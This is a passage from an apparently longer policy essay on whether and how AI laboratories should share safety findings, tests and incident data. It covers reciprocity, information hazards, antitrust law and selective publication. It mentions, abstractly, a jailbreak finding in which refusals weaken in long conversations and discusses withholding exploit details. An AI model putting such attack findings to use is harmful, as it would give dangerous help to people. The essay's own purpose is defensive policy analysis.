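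- *Reciprocity.* If each laboratory builds one such dataset and all five swap, each spends 10 and receives 20. The business each loses through its own dataset roughly equals what it wins through the other four. A laboratory that took four datasets and contributed nothing would do even better, so the group has to exclude those that don't contribute. That would also exclude a start-up with nothing to trade, unless it could contribute money or staff time.
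- *A legal duty.* A law that merely required laboratories to share what they built could backfire. The dataset that cost 3 would now bring its maker 4 − 3 − 2 = −1, so nobody would build it. The law would also have to require laboratories to do the work or help pay for it.

A legal duty to share makes most sense for information that laboratories already produce, such as incident records, or could produce with little extra effort. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes that frontier developers openly release a small relative of their large model, which would take one extra distillation run. Outside researchers could then develop safety methods on the small model and share them with the developers. The benefit depends on whether those methods also work on the large model, which is least certain for dangers that appear only in larger models. If the law also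 required developers to insure themselves through a mutual insurer that they own together, it would in effect compel them to fund shared safety research.

### Four things to share

Suppose a laboratory finds that its model becomes more likely to help with dangerous requests in long conversations. The laboratory could share four things, which carry different risks.

| | Example | Main risk | Reasonable audience |
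|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Refusals weaken after about 50 turns | Attackers learn where to look | Usually everyone |
| Method | How to simulate long conversations and score the replies | Someone adapts it to search for attacks | Usually everyone, unless it works as an attack tool |
| Test items | 500 complete test conversations | Developers train on them | Vetted laboratories and evaluators |
| Attack details | The wording that reliably gets a dangerous answer | Immediate misuse | Affected developers and a few evaluators |

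People who argue for and against openness can both be right, because supporters often have findings and methods in mind, while opponents are thinking about attacks.

### Information hazards

Defensive work often carries an information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that tools for finding software vulnerabilities may also help malicious actors exploit them. Even a general description can give people ideas. ARC Evals, for example, found that its tests had inspired the creator of Auto-GPT.

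The best reply is to publish the result and restrict the details. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends publishing totals and giving affected organisations and authorised reviewers controlled access to the detailed evidence. It points out that publishing exact prompts and reusable templates would make misuse easier and spoil the benchmark.

*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) takes this approach to tests of whether AI agents can exploit software flaws. Its researchers reported the real flaws privately and published anonymised outcomes, but withheld the private targets, exploit instructions, patches and raw records of the agents' work. They acknowledge that others therefore can't fully rerun the study. A trusted second team with access to the restricted material could reduce this problem.

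How long details should stay private depends on whether defenders can act before attackers do. A 90-day embargo gives the developer of an open-weight model time to prepare a better release, but people will keep using the old copies, which will be just as vulnerable when the embargo ends.

### Capabilities and commercial secrecy

Safety research can also reveal how to build a stronger model. A study of why agents lose track of long tasks helps evaluators predict failures, but competitors can also use it to decide what to train on. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions in METR's November assessment.

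This is a good reason to withhold a training method from competitors, but not from an evaluator that doesn't build frontier models. Anthropic did let METR see the material. The reason also doesn't apply to most failures. A competitor that learns that Claude gives bad medical advice in one situation can test for the same problem and perhaps mention it in sales pitches, but it gets very little help in building a better model.

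Publishing capability research would not necessarily speed up the industry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models laboratories that race for a prize while their research raises a danger they all share. If every laboratory published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead by doing more research, and each would have to take into account the full danger its work created. In a version with three laboratories, removing only the race leaves 0.33% of effort going into research, while full publication can lower the figure to 0.06%, the level the laboratories would choose together.

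That result depends on everyone publishing everything. A laboratory that keeps some research private has a reason to speed up again, and if only domestic laboratories took part, they would also need to limit foreign access to what they published. Anthropic's choice in November was whether to publish alone, which would have given its rivals its methods without getting theirs. The model therefore supports a binding agreement more than it supports one company publishing on its own. In the model, publishing safety findings is a separate policy with different effects, so fear of acceleration doesn't justify keeping those findings secret too.

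Laboratories also have a commercial reason for secrecy, because testing is expensive and a company that does it well may win cautious customers. Waiting a short time before sharing, such as publishing a new testing method six months after first using it, can protect some of that advantage while still giving everyone else the method. A delay like that would be much harder to defend for a serious flaw that also affects other companies' products.

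### Shared blind spots

Laboratories that all use the same tests can all miss the same danger. Suppose five laboratories' models have the same flaw, and each laboratory's test has a 30% chance of missing it. If all five adopt one of these tests, there is a 30% chance that nobody finds the flaw. If they keep five different tests and share them all, and the tests miss flaws independently, the chance falls to 0.3^5, or about 0.24%.

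The objection is a strong argument against replacing many tests with one standard, but it supports sharing. Tests don't fail independently, because the people who write them read the same papers and often use the same models as judges, so the benefit would be smaller than if they did. A sensible arrangement would be for all laboratories to use a small common set of tests, which makes results comparable, and for each to add its own tests and share them later.

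Shared tests also influence what developers work on. If a company knows that the industry will compare models on refusals, it may improve refusals and neglect how its agents behave over a long task. Hiding the test items prevents developers from memorising answers, but they can still concentrate on the subjects tested. Preventing that would require new subjects chosen by people outside the companies.

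### Competition law

Competitors who meet to discuss safety could use the meetings to restrict competition. For example, six large companies might agree that every responsible developer must run a $5 million test before each release. They could easily afford it, while a start-up might have to leave the market. The six companies might also learn each other's launch dates by exchanging results on unreleased models.

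US antitrust law judges most agreements between competitors by a "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits, but it automatically condemns some kinds, such as price fixing. Sending a competitor a jailbreak so that it can protect its model is very different from price fixing. Agreeing to hold back new models is much more similar. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* notes that such an agreement could resemble a restriction on output, which courts may condemn without weighing any benefits.

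Legal concerns seem to deter companies from even some of the safer exchanges. A Just Security article reports that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' concerns as a central reason for not working together more. The Frontier Model Forum's director testified that its members had cautiously discussed how to identify distillation but, because of antitrust concerns, had not discussed how to counter it. The US agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024, which left companies' lawyers with even less guidance. The article recommends a proposed law that its writers helped to develop, so they have an interest in making the problem look serious, but the testimony supports them.

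The companies have described the antitrust problem differently. Just Security reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all called for government action and suggested that antitrust concerns are a barrier. Yet OpenAI's Chris Lehane saw no need for a waiver, and Claims Journal reports that he cited the airline industry as a precedent for working together on safety. These positions are compatible if Lehane meant sharing safety information and the calls for government action concern joint decisions about releases. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller also thinks companies have more room to coordinate under existing law than the debate over a waiver suggests.

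Critics suspect that the companies want protection from competition. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) describes the call for an exemption as "a ruse". Law360 reports that the Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging" (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*) and that the head of the Federal Trade Commission doubted their sincerity (*FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). In September a private lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow AI development (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). No court had upheld the plaintiffs' claims when the suit was reported. The plaintiffs want governments to set binding safety rules, according to Open Magazine (*AI Safety or Collusion?*).

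Nearly all of this criticism concerns a coordinated slowdown, and little of it applies to telling a competitor that its model leaks passwords. The bill from Senators Schiff and Banks is harder to judge because it would protect companies that exchange information as well as companies that jointly delay a model because of dangers listed in the bill. A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address those dangers. It would also have to notify the Justice Department before any joint delay, and the department could ask a court to stop the delay.

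In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of a panel of antitrust specialists opposed an exemption for agreements to slow or coordinate releases, but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that a ban on competitive bidding was justified because cheap work would endanger the public.

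Guidance would be quicker to issue and easier to correct, but it binds only the agencies that issue it, so it wouldn't stop a private lawsuit like the one filed in September. In 2014 the agencies announced that antitrust law shouldn't block legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats. Companies were still unsure, so Congress turned that into legal protection in 2015. A similar law for AI could protect the exchange of flaws, tests and incident reports and leave joint delays for a separate debate. It would cover most of the sharing with the clearest benefits and give critics of a slowdown much less to object to.

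### Publication as publicity

A company may publish safety research to look responsible. This motive can affect which findings it publishes, even if each one is true. If a model fails 6 of 20 tests and its developer publishes only ten of the results, including one failure, readers see a failure rate of 10% instead of 30%.

Academic incentives also distort the record. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that a surprising attack makes a clearer paper than a gradual improvement in defences, which a new attack can later show to be ineffective. The published literature may therefore make models look easier to break and harder to protect than they are. Company publicity has the opposite bias, but there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out.

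A developer accused of seeking publicity can respond by announcing its tests before it runs them and then publishing every result, including the failures. Charnock and colleagues suggest that publishing a developer's planned follow-up could make the developer more accountable for fixing the problems evaluators find. A company that mainly wanted good publicity would be less willing to publish a list of problems it hadn't yet fixed.
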